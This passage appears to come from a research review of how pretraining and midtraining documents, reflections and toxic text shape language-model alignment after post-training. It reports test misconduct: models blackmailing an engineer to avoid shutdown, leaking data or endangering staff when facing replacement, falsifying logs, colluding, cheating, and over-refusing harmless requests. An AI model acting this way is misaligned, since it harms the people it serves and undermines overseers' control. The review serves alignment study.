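|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 8.0 → 4.9 | 0.77 |
| During midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% | 12.7 → 2.7 | 0.40 |
| After midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% | 89 → 4.1 | 0.32 |

Adding the documents at the very end gave almost the same final result as including them throughout, with less than a tenth of the text, which makes it easier for a developer to try several sets of documents. But late documents lost more of their effect in post-training, when the rate of bad choices rose from 0.9% to 14.4%. That increase is large in percentage points as well as in log-odds, which exaggerate differences between rates close to zero. A base model's behavior is therefore a poor guide to how the finished assistant will behave.

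General ability fell modestly but unevenly. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the good examples ran throughout training, and to 47% when they came late. The model with good examples throughout dropped from 85% to 74% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. The extra text or the changed order of the data is a more likely cause than the good behaviour in the documents, because the model with bad examples throughout averaged 46% and also did badly on PIQA. Scores on MMLU fell from 53% to 47% in both models that received good examples late, although Tice and colleagues say that general knowledge remained largely consistent.

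### Objections to the experiment

Good examples reduced bad choices on the textbook questions from 40% to 6%. The researchers wrote the documents from the other test questions, and no document matched the textbook ones, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. It may still have learned something narrow, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on similar subjects.

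Tice and colleagues also tried documents that matched the test less closely. For one set, they had old novels rewritten to include friendly AI characters, such as a loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. Another set contained about 29,000 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special token. Both sets improved the test results much less than the targeted documents did. The researchers acknowledge that the targeted documents may have worked mainly because they were similar to the test, but they also point out that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery. The altered novels are the closest thing in this experiment to data rewriting, and their poor results suggest that adding pleasant AI characters to existing text is not enough.

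On a two-choice test, a model that ignored the question would choose the bad option half the time. The unfiltered model did so 45% of the time, so it may have been guessing more than favouring misconduct. If so, the good examples partly taught the model to recognise which option was better. The test does detect some misalignment, since models that the researchers fine-tuned on harmful advice did much worse on it. But choosing an option is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and these models were too small to carry out such tasks.

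The post-training was also a weak baseline, because its safety examples did not match the failures in the test. Tice and colleagues argue that this does not affect their main finding, that text about AI shapes a model's behaviour. That is fair, but the mismatch does weaken the claim that adding documents beats relying on post-training alone. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose SFT and DPO they largely copied, chose the bad option 13.6% of the time with the "AI assistant" prompt. Their own model with good examples chose it 12.4% of the time. The comparison is loose, because Olmo 3 had far more pretraining and is more capable. Still, a model can apparently reach a similar rate without millions of documents written for the purpose.

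The experiment does not show whether the documents work because of their content or because they come before post-training. Adding them at the end of base training gave a strong result, which suggests that the exact timing matters less than the content. But no model was trained on the documents after SFT, or on the same lessons written as example conversations, so a developer cannot tell whether the material would work as well in SFT as in pretraining.

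### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI addressed some of these objections by running the experiment on a stronger model with more realistic tests. Its researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems and another on the same number about misbehaving ones. Both sets came from the dataset that Tice and colleagues had published, and each contained about 340 million tokens. They did not train a third copy on either set.

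All three models then went through SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on science and programming tests. They reasoned before answering the alignment questions, whereas the smaller models only had to choose a letter.

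On the original two-choice questions, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models did much better than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, which left less room for improvement.

Seven tests based on conversations gave a different result. They included tests of deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and willingness to remove safety checks. On five of the seven, whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made little difference. The model trained on good examples behaved better in a blackmail scenario, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a broad test of concern for people's long-term interests. Both models did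 at least as well as the third model on every test, and clearly better on those two.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making alignment more salient to the model, whichever way the AI in the story behaves. That would explain why both kinds of document helped. But the third model had no extra documents, so the comparison doesn't show whether their subject matter was responsible. A copy trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject would have tested this.

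On the tests that required the three models to carry out tasks, their average results did not differ significantly. These tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming problems. The model trained on good examples did best on two of the scheming tests, which involved colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, but worst on one about checking long documents.

Reinforcement learning had a larger effect. During training, scores improved on all the conversation tests except blackmail, even though the rewards were for reasoning tasks, not safety. The researchers caution that they tried only one type of document and that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Documents added earlier might also have had a more lasting effect. The result is therefore evidence against using this set of documents in this pipeline, but other kinds of midtraining might still work.

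### Documents about Claude's constitution

Kutasov and colleagues used a different kind of document to address a failure Anthropic had already seen in its models. In a fictional scenario, an AI agent that could blackmail an engineer learns that he plans to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of trials. The researchers attribute this to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary conversations without tool use. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what pretraining text suggested an AI would do. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a related scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

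The researchers generated blog posts, podcast transcripts, papers and other texts about Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should think and behave. They added stories about AI characters who live up to it. Many of the stories concerned ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The stories also described the characters' reasons and inner states, which chat transcripts seldom do. The researchers trained base models on this material and then applied SFT using a general set of conversations.

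After SFT, the blackmail rate was 19% with the best large dataset and 65% without the documents. An appendix gives 25% for a dataset of more than 300 million tokens. The rate was still falling as the corpus approached 350 million tokens. A much smaller set of stories, totaling 14 million tokens, also reduced misconduct significantly.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasts by preparing four versions of a smaller Claude model. The first received only general SFT. The second was trained on the constitution documents before the same SFT. The third and fourth were trained on the documents and then on better SFT data, which covered harmlessness for the third and questions about the model's values for the fourth. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness.

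Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout the run on blackmail-type scenarios, questions about the constitution and a broad automated assessment of behaviour. In the baseline, reinforcement learning reduced misconduct only slightly before progress stalled. The comparison between the first two versions matters most here because they differed only in the documents.

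Kutasov and colleagues go further and say that the documents interact positively with reinforcement learning. To establish that, the lead would have to grow, not just persist. The test was also fairly easy, since the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, and they say that good reinforcement learning remains necessary.

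Some of their other results show how much SFT can do by itself. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of transcripts in which an AI resists temptations much like those in the test. Average misconduct across three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 1% when they instead used 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The last step in preparing these conversations was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19%. Rewriting therefore accounted for most of the drop, but it was applied to example answers for SFT, not to a pretraining corpus.

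The 65% and the 22% come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the two methods. They do weaken the argument that only changes to pretraining text can fix this kind of failure. The researchers found that the benefits of documents, better SFT and more varied reinforcement learning added up, and they use all three in production. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test. But several parts of the training changed at once, and Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios that closely resembled the test.

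Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the format of the training data matters separately from its content. They turned each set of constitution documents into conversations containing the same information and trained separate models on them. The models trained on documents learned the facts about their constitution better, but their advantage was small on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour. The document format therefore seems to matter more for teaching a model what its developers want than for getting the model to act on it.

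### A larger test with a better control

In *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter base model. They midtrained it on a mix of documents about Anthropic's constitution and ordinary pretraining text. The control model was midtrained on the ordinary text alone, whereas OpenAI's third model had skipped midtraining. The researchers tested the models right after midtraining, after SFT, and after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

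The models trained on the constitution had lower blackmail rates than the control in all three measurements, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. They also kept their lead on questions about AI safety. The blackmail rate rose after SFT in every model, including the control. Knowledge and reasoning scores did not get worse.

Right after midtraining, the models also did better when a user pushed back over two turns, when two values conflicted, and when the prompt suggested that nobody was monitoring them, but these gains disappeared after SFT. Cho and colleagues suggest that training on documents teaches a model how to behave by default but does not prepare it to resist pressure. The blackmail result doesn't fit this explanation well, because that scenario also puts the model under considerable pressure.

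Their post-training was small by the standards of leading models and included neither DPO nor reinforcement learning. They also didn't train a comparison model on the same content during SFT. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, another test of the approach, compares midtraining with SFT. SFT improved every alignment measure, while midtraining improved most of them and often added to the gains from SFT. These results support using both.

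### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the documents said, what training came next and how the researchers tested the models.

| | Documents | Later training | Where the benefit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AI systems facing dilemmas from the test | SFT and DPO, with safety data on other failures | Two-choice questions |
| OpenAI | A smaller set of the same kind | Reasoning SFT and RL, no safety data | Two-choice questions; some conversation tests, with good or bad examples |
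| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories | General SFT, then RL for harmlessness | Blackmail-type scenarios, constitution questions, automated assessment |
| Cho and colleagues | Anthropic's constitution | SFT, then mathematics | Blackmail and safety questions, but not tests of pressure or conflict |

Both companies used a little over 300 million tokens, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Part of it comes from the comparisons they chose. OpenAI emphasises the difference between the effects of good and bad examples, a difference that mostly vanished outside the two-choice questions. Kutasov and colleagues compared good documents with no documents. By that comparison, OpenAI's documents also helped in conversations, and its blackmail result agrees with Anthropic's. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor the one on Nemotron included documents about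 bad behaviour, so neither can show that the good behaviour in the documents caused the effect.

Results still conflict on agentic tasks, where OpenAI found no benefit on average. The content of the documents may be one reason. Anthropic's documents described, by name, the character that later training would build on and explained the reasons for its conduct. OpenAI's described various fictional AI systems in particular situations. A model that does not associate those systems with itself may learn how they behave without behaving the same way. The effect of the name "Claude" on misconduct makes this explanation plausible, but nobody has tested it by putting both kinds of document through the same pipeline.

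The kind of later training probably matters too. Reinforcement learning for harmlessness rewards the behaviour that Anthropic's documents describe, while reinforcement learning with a mathematics or code checker does not reinforce it. Another group at Anthropic has proposed midtraining on a model's rules to shape what the model learns from later alignment examples. OpenAI's experiment included no such examples, so it could not have detected this benefit.

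If salience matters more than good example, as OpenAI suggests, rewriting every story about a deceptive AI into one about an honest AI might remove text that helps a model recognise deception. Filtering could do the same, and in the original experiment it was much less effective than adding good examples. Rewriting that keeps the bad behaviour and explains what is wrong with it, as Maini and colleagues did with harmful web pages, would avoid this problem. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of rewriting.

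## How the effect depends on the fine-tuning that follows

The same change to the training text can make a model better or worse, depending on how developers train it afterwards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that training a model on documents about its intended values changes what it later learns from the same fine-tuning examples. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted moral reflections into web text, and part of the benefit appeared only when the SFT answers used the same voice. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added abusive text to a small model's corpus. The base model was more toxic than one trained without that text, but after DPO it was less toxic. These results are evidence against additivity, the assumption that a change to the data adds the same benefit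 whatever training follows.

### One set of examples, two lessons

Example answers rarely show which value they reflect. A model trained to prefer cream cheese to Brie might learn to like affordable things, American things or just cream cheese. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested whether training a model on other texts first can determine which of these preferences it learns. They wrote two specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other by a liking for American culture. They generated a varied set of texts discussing each specification and trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

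The model trained on affordability documents generalised to preferring cheaper and more accessible items in art, transport and fashion, while the other generalised to more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that received the documents and general instruction tuning, but no cheese conversations, showed the intended values less strongly. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents have to present the preference as a result of the value, and mentioning both in the same text is not enough.

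Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They calculated the interaction between training on the documents and training on the cheese conversations, using the formula in the first section of this reference. A higher score here means more of the intended value, so a positive interaction means that each kind of training makes the other more effective. The table gives the interaction in percentage points.

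| | Affordability | Pro-America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

The effect averages about six points but is inconsistent. Six of the twelve estimates are clearly above zero, and a seventh (Gemma's +4.3) is marginal. The model with the largest effect for one value shows no significant effect for the other. The error margins don't account for differences between training runs, because Baines and colleagues trained each version only once.

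The interaction can be positive even when the examples lowered the score. With the pro-America documents, OLMo gave fewer pro-American answers with the cheese conversations than without them, but its interaction is still +9.2 because the conversations lowered the score even more in the version without documents. Much of the effect in these six models came from the documents alone, which weakens the claim that the documents work by changing what the model learns from the examples.

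### Documents and examples against agentic misconduct

Li, Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent finds out that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. They wrote a specification that explains why fear of being shut down distorts judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models on documents about the specification, and then on single-turn conversations in which the assistant follows it. In one version, the assistant also writes out its reasoning.

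The table gives average rates of misconduct. The first figure in each cell comes from the original study, and the second comes from Baines and colleagues, who retested the released models.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% / 67% | 54% / 51% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% / 48% | 14% / 14% |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5% / 3% | 7% / 11% |

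The original study plots the rate for documents alone in a chart. Its text says only that neither documents nor fine-tuning alone "comes close" to the combination. The other three rates still show what an interaction would require. For Qwen2.5, if documents alone leave a misconduct rate of $d$ percent, the interaction is

$$I = 5 - d - 48 + 68 = 25 - d.$$

For Qwen2.5, the two methods therefore reinforce each other if documents alone leave the rate above 25%, which seems likely from the description. For Qwen3, the same sum gives $47 - d$, so the methods reinforce each other only if documents alone lower the rate by less than seven points. On the log-odds scale, the thresholds fall to about 11% for Qwen2.5 and 35% for Qwen3. The case for reinforcement is good for Qwen2.5 but uncertain for Qwen3, where documents add a benefit of only about three points in the second measurement.

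Documents can also replace some of the examples. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same misconduct rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples didn't include reasoning, and about 10 times fewer when they did. But as the number of examples with reasoning rose towards 80,000, Qwen3's misconduct rate approached zero with or without documents. The documents would therefore help a developer with few examples a lot, but might make no difference on this test to one with many. Each misconduct rate comes from a single training run.

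The contents of the specification mattered too. When it contained only rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases, compared with 12% when the specification had more detailed rules and 2% when it explained the values behind the rules.

These experiments provide less evidence about pretraining than the method's name suggests. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that the misconduct tests started from models that had already gone through instruction tuning, so the models were trained on the documents after ordinary post-training and before the alignment examples. The Decoder also notes that the group studied only one form of misalignment and did not test the method against reinforcement learning.

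### When the examples conflict with the documents

The fine-tuning examples in these experiments agreed with the documents the model had trained on earlier. Real SFT datasets contain mistakes and inconsistencies, so Baines and colleagues replaced some of the Qwen examples with answers that violate the specification. The rates below are for Qwen2.5.

| Share of conflicting examples | Without documents | With documents |
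|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |
| 20% | Higher than with documents | 67% |

When 20% of the examples conflicted, the model with documents returned to the rate it had before any alignment training. Documents helped at every share of conflicting examples, but a share of just 2% cut the odds ratio between the two models from about 12 to about 4. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples conflicted.

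Baines and colleagues found an even stronger effect in an invented setting, where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AI clerks who follow a charter that allocates work fairly and ignores price, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens from one set or the other. They then fine-tuned both versions on the same 8,192 examples, in which the crew chosen under the charter was always also the cheapest.

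On new voyages where the two rules conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the price-trained model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result in a much larger model, with a clearer contrast. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule. After that, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the price-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In ordinary conversation, the charter-trained model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

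The effect depended on the type of training as well as the examples. In a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34 points after SFT, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. The result fits OpenAI's observation that the harm from documents about badly behaved AI systems tended to disappear after reasoning post-training.

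Fine-tuning on part of a specification had mixed effects on the rest. When all the examples followed the charter but did not involve two of its seven clauses, the charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%. In another experiment, the researchers invented a dialect of Python, trained models on documents about eight of its rules, and fine-tuned them on examples of four. During fine-tuning, use of the other four rules fell from 75% to 50% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 48% to 9% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The examples may have taught the models that only the demonstrated rules apply in practice.

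Both settings are artificial, and the researchers trained most versions only once. The rest of the pretraining text supports honesty and kindness but not a fictional charter, so ordinary values may be harder to override with 2% of the examples.

### Reflections inserted into web text

Minder and colleagues came closer to data rewriting because they annotated the pretraining corpus itself. They wanted to give the model a consistent persona from the start, which post-training could then turn into the assistant. They define a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's texts.

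They started with 500 billion tokens of general text and rated every document with the harm classifier that Maini and colleagues built. They then annotated all documents rated 3 or higher and an equal volume of harmless ones, about 10% of the corpus in total. For each document, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote a short first-person reflection based on a 35-article constitution. In the forum post about well water, for example, a reflection might come after the threat to the neighbours, object to it in the assistant's voice and cite an article on dignity. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

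The reflection goes in at a random point, after a special marker that also introduces the assistant's turns in later conversations. Let $x_1,\dots,x_T$ be the document, $k$ the insertion point, $m$ the marker and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ the reflection. The training loss is then

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(r_j\mid x_{\le k}, m, r_{<j}).$$

The first sum is the ordinary pretraining loss. The second trains the model to produce the reflection, a comment on the document, from the text before it. When predicting the rest of the document, the model cannot use the reflection, and the position numbers continue as if it were not there.

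The researchers trained one set of models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and another with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Each set had five main versions:

- an ordinary model
- a model trained without the documents rated as harmful
- a model with reflections from the first token
- a model with reflections only in midtraining, the final stage in which the learning rate falls to zero
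- a model with reflections throughout and again in midtraining

All five then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, with no preference training or reinforcement learning.

Generating the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as much as pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model. The classifier flagged a lot of harmless text. When Claude Opus 4.6 re-rated 975 documents from the classifier's most severe category, it confirmed that rating for fewer than 3% and rated 61% benign. Many of the reflections on "harmful" documents were therefore about ordinary text.

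### Matching the SFT answers

In the standard recipe, the model that wrote the reflections also wrote the SFT answers, guided by the same constitution. The answers included first-person reflections and cited articles. To test whether this match matters, Minder and colleagues kept the same prompts but used the original answers from the source datasets. They measured how much the matched answers improved the model with early reflections and how much they improved the ordinary model. The difference between the two improvements is the interaction between early reflections and matched answers.

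In moral dilemmas, the model with early reflections was clearly less likely to choose risky options, but only if its SFT answers matched the reflections. The researchers call this link between the pretrained character and the assistant "persona binding". Constitution scores and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) depended much less on the match. Using the same marker in pretraining and SFT had only a small effect, so the content and style of the answers mattered more than the marker.

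The experiment doesn't show which feature of the matched answers caused the effect, because they share their values, voice and author with the reflections. Testing SFT answers in the same voice but without the constitution's values, or with those values in another voice, would separate these explanations. A developer can produce such answers with little compute, since generating the matched set took only about 160 GPU-hours.

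Another test shows that the assistant retains some of what it learned in pretraining even when SFT does not repeat it. The researchers tested five articles of the constitution, each time removing every SFT example that cited the article. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average. The ordinary model never cited it, since it had no way of knowing that the article existed. The result shows that not all of the assistant's references to the constitution come from SFT, though it does not show that the assistant follows the articles it cites.

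In a smaller comparison, Minder and colleagues tested SafeLM, a model by Maini and colleagues whose training combined filtering, rewriting, refusal dialogues and tags. The released chat version refused 33.2% of harmless requests. When Minder and colleagues applied their own SFT to the SafeLM base model, the rate fell to 17.3%, but jailbreaks succeeded more often. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the choice of SFT data largely determined how the model balanced caution and helpfulness.

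### Early reflections for values, late ones for refusals

The best time to insert the reflections depends on the intended benefit. In the larger models, inserting them from the start of training reduced risky choices in dilemmas by about 18 points compared with the ordinary model and 19 compared with the midtraining-only model. It also improved scores on a test of the constitution, with results about 14 points higher than the midtraining-only model's on the hardest questions. Inserting reflections only in midtraining hardly changed the models' values, but it protected against jailbreaks at least as well as inserting them from the start.

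The advantage of starting early was much smaller in the 1.7-billion-parameter models, at about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the hard constitution questions. Minder and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with the pretraining budget, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the models differed in both the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

These findings differ from those of Tice and colleagues, whose documents about well-behaved AI systems worked almost as well when they came at the end of base training. But those documents closely resembled the test questions, whereas the dilemmas here were unlike anything in the reflections. Late training may be enough to teach a particular kind of answer but not a general set of values. The comparison of early and late reflections is also imperfect because the special midtraining stage scored the model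 only on the reflections and placed only one document in each training window, which raised the number of steps from about 25,000 to 72,895.

Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in SFT from 0% to 60%, keeping the total number of examples fixed. Models with early reflections stayed ahead on the constitution and the dilemmas at every share, and adding safety examples had little effect on either test. The safety examples mainly reduced successful jailbreaks, and most of that reduction came from the first 5%. The two interventions therefore had different main effects, as one would expect of complementary methods. All these SFT mixtures used matched answers, so the result does not contradict persona binding.

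The tests of values share a weakness with those of Tice and colleagues, because the model only chooses among listed options. The small models often hedged or refused when they could write freely, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave each option. The constitution test covers the same articles as the reflections, so the dilemmas are better evidence of generalisation. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning.

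### When toxic text makes detoxification easier

In the experiments so far, later training strengthened or weakened the benefit of a change to the data. Li, Chen and colleagues found a case where it turned harm into benefit. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus, in steps of five percentage points, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained each version twice.

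They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including a prompt asking for respectful text, and SFT and DPO on general datasets. They looked most closely at steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it generates text. For each attention head (a component that combines information from different tokens), they trained a simple classifier to tell toxic from harmless passages. They took the 30 heads whose classifiers worked best and shifted their activity away from toxicity, at a weak, medium or strong setting.

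The table shows the average toxicity of continuations of prompts from the ToxiGen dataset, which Shao and colleagues also used. The scores come from an automatic classifier and run from 0 to 100.

| Method | Filtered text only | With 10% 4chan | Effect of the 4chan text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | +8.10 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | −3.05 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 | −1.65 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | −11.41 |
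| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | −20.05 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | −17.19 |

The 4chan text makes the model more toxic before any intervention, but less toxic after each of the interventions. For DPO, the interaction is $-11.41 - 8.10 = -19.51$ points. A second set of prompts shows the same pattern, with the effect of the 4chan text changing from +14.93 points without intervention to −16.65 after DPO. This is the clearest interaction in the evidence so far. As in the Arabic comparison, the effect changes direction, so measuring it in odds instead of points cannot remove the interaction.

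The idealised theory of preference training cannot explain this either. If answers are either good or bad and the reward is the same for both models, the model that starts out worse can catch up with the other but never overtake it. The added text must therefore have changed something other than the initial rate of bad answers.

Li, Chen and colleagues think that it gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They measure how entangled a concept $i$ is by its largest overlap with any other:

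$$E_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with one of them (or points exactly the opposite way). In a toy network with 12 patterns and four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and they became less so as the researchers added more examples. When a concept is highly entangled, pushing the model away from it also disturbs unrelated ones.

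The real models provide some support for this. Classifiers trained on the internal activity of the model with 25% 4chan text identified toxic passages more accurately, by about one percentage point on average. More importantly, a few attention heads became especially useful for this, and steering uses those heads. This explains the steering results better than the DPO results, because DPO does not search for a particular direction.

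Strong steering raised next-token loss on ordinary web text to 3.23 for the model whose training data included 4chan text, compared with 2.88 for the filtered model, so comparing the two at equal steering strength could mislead. But with weak steering, the 4chan model had lower ToxiGen toxicity than the filtered model had with strong steering, and its loss was only 2.65, so its advantage is not just a result of damage from steering.

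With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% toxic text and rose again beyond that, though it stayed below the level of the filtered model. The researchers describe 25% as exaggerated and do not recommend it. The evidence on jailbreaks is weak. After strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful prompts against the model trained with 4chan text and on 46% against the model trained without it. If the two sets of results are independent, this gap is only about one and a half times its standard error.

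The experiment used models that are very small by current standards, and the best proportion of toxic text could be quite different in larger ones. The control corpus was filtered, not rewritten, so the result doesn't show that rewriting would fail. However, a variation by Minder and colleagues suggests that learning to predict the original text matters. When their 1.7-billion-parameter model learned the reflections but no longer learned to predict the harmful documents, its score on the constitution fell to about that of the ordinary model.

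### Choosing the text and the post-training together

A developer who tested only the base models in the 4chan experiment would choose the filtered corpus, even though the unfiltered one leads to less toxic output after DPO. Comparing the candidate models after the post-training they will receive is safer. This is practical when post-training is short, because developers can reuse one pretrained model for several recipes.

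The results on persona binding suggest using the same guidelines to rewrite the corpus and to write the SFT answers. If the rewriter explains why an insult is harmful, SFT answers that explain their refusals may bring out more of what the model has learned than a fixed refusal sentence would. None of the three main experiments tested this on a corpus where a rewriter had replaced the original text. It is also important to check the SFT set for examples that contradict the corpus, since they can remove much of the benefit even if they make up only 2% of the set.

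The case for keeping toxic text in the training data depends on who controls the finished model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can apply steering to every answer. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without steering, and a model trained with 4chan text is then more toxic than one trained without it.

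## Tests under attack and further fine-tuning

Changing the training text can complement post-training because it sometimes protects a model where post-training does not. Post-training often loses its effect when someone fine-tunes the model again, even on harmless data. Maini and colleagues found that a model pretrained on rewritten web text, refusals and moral lessons kept more of its safety than one made safe only by SFT, but most of that gain came from the refusals and lessons. In a small artificial world, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found that rewriting protected a model less well than filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, give the clearest example of data changes and another safeguard complementing each other, but they combined filtering with a specialised safeguard, not rewriting with RLHF.

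The attacks in these experiments require different levels of access. A direct request states the harmful aim openly, and almost any model with safety examples in its SFT data refuses it. Other attacks manipulate the model's input but leave its weights unchanged, while fine-tuning changes the weights. A customer may fine-tune a model innocently, for example to make it better at mathematics, or an attacker may fine-tune it on harmful examples.

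### What Maini and colleagues put in the corpus

The treatment of each web text depended on its harm rating, from 0 to 5. Llama 3.1-8B rewrote texts rated 1 to 3. The model was instructed to keep the facts, explain why the subject is sensitive, put a statement of context before any sensitive idea, and make every sentence safe when read on its own. Twelve prompts produced a range of formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures.

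The researchers made the refusal dialogues from texts rated 4 or 5. The speaker who refuses also has to acknowledge the request without judging the person and offer an alternative where there is one. The researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations to vary the dialogues. Llama then turned the dialogues into articles that teach the same moral lesson without the conversation.

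They inserted their warning tags at random into harmful text, at about 5% of token positions. During generation, a search called SafeBeam uses the tags to choose between possible continuations. At each step, it discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and went through nearly the same SFT, which included safety examples. None received DPO or RLHF, so the control model, which was pretrained on the original text, represents ordinary practice without preference training. The experiment therefore tests whether changing the pretraining data adds any benefit beyond that of SFT.

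### Safety before and after harmless fine-tuning

Before SFT, the control model complied with 44% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained model with 11%. After SFT, all the models looked similar, with attack success rates that Maini and colleagues describe as near zero. They then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety, and the control's attack success rate rose to 38.8%. They call this nearly a fourfold increase, which would put the earlier rate at about 10%, higher than "near zero" suggests.

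The table shows the rates after the mathematics training. Each row after the second adds one ingredient to the row above it.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% |
| Only texts rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten texts | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral-education texts | 20.0% |
| Plus tags, with SafeBeam | about 8% |

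Filtering alone made the model less safe. Adding rewriting brought the rate to only 5.2 points below the control's. The refusal dialogues lowered it by another 8.5 points and the moral lessons by 5.1, so Maini and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that moral education brought the largest gain. The order of the steps may also have affected these results, because each ingredient was tested only on top of the earlier ones.

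The results therefore support teaching refusal during pretraining more strongly than they support rewriting. The refusal dialogues resemble SFT examples, but the control model was not given the same dialogues during SFT, so the gain could come from the larger number of refusals rather than their timing.

The rate after mathematics training was about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining text and about 30% when they appeared only in SFT. The second model had also gone through standard pretraining, so it apparently lacked the rewritten texts and refusals as well as the early tags. The fall from 20% to 8% in the table is a fairer measure of what the tags and SafeBeam add. That part of the protection disappears if someone runs the model with an ordinary generation procedure.

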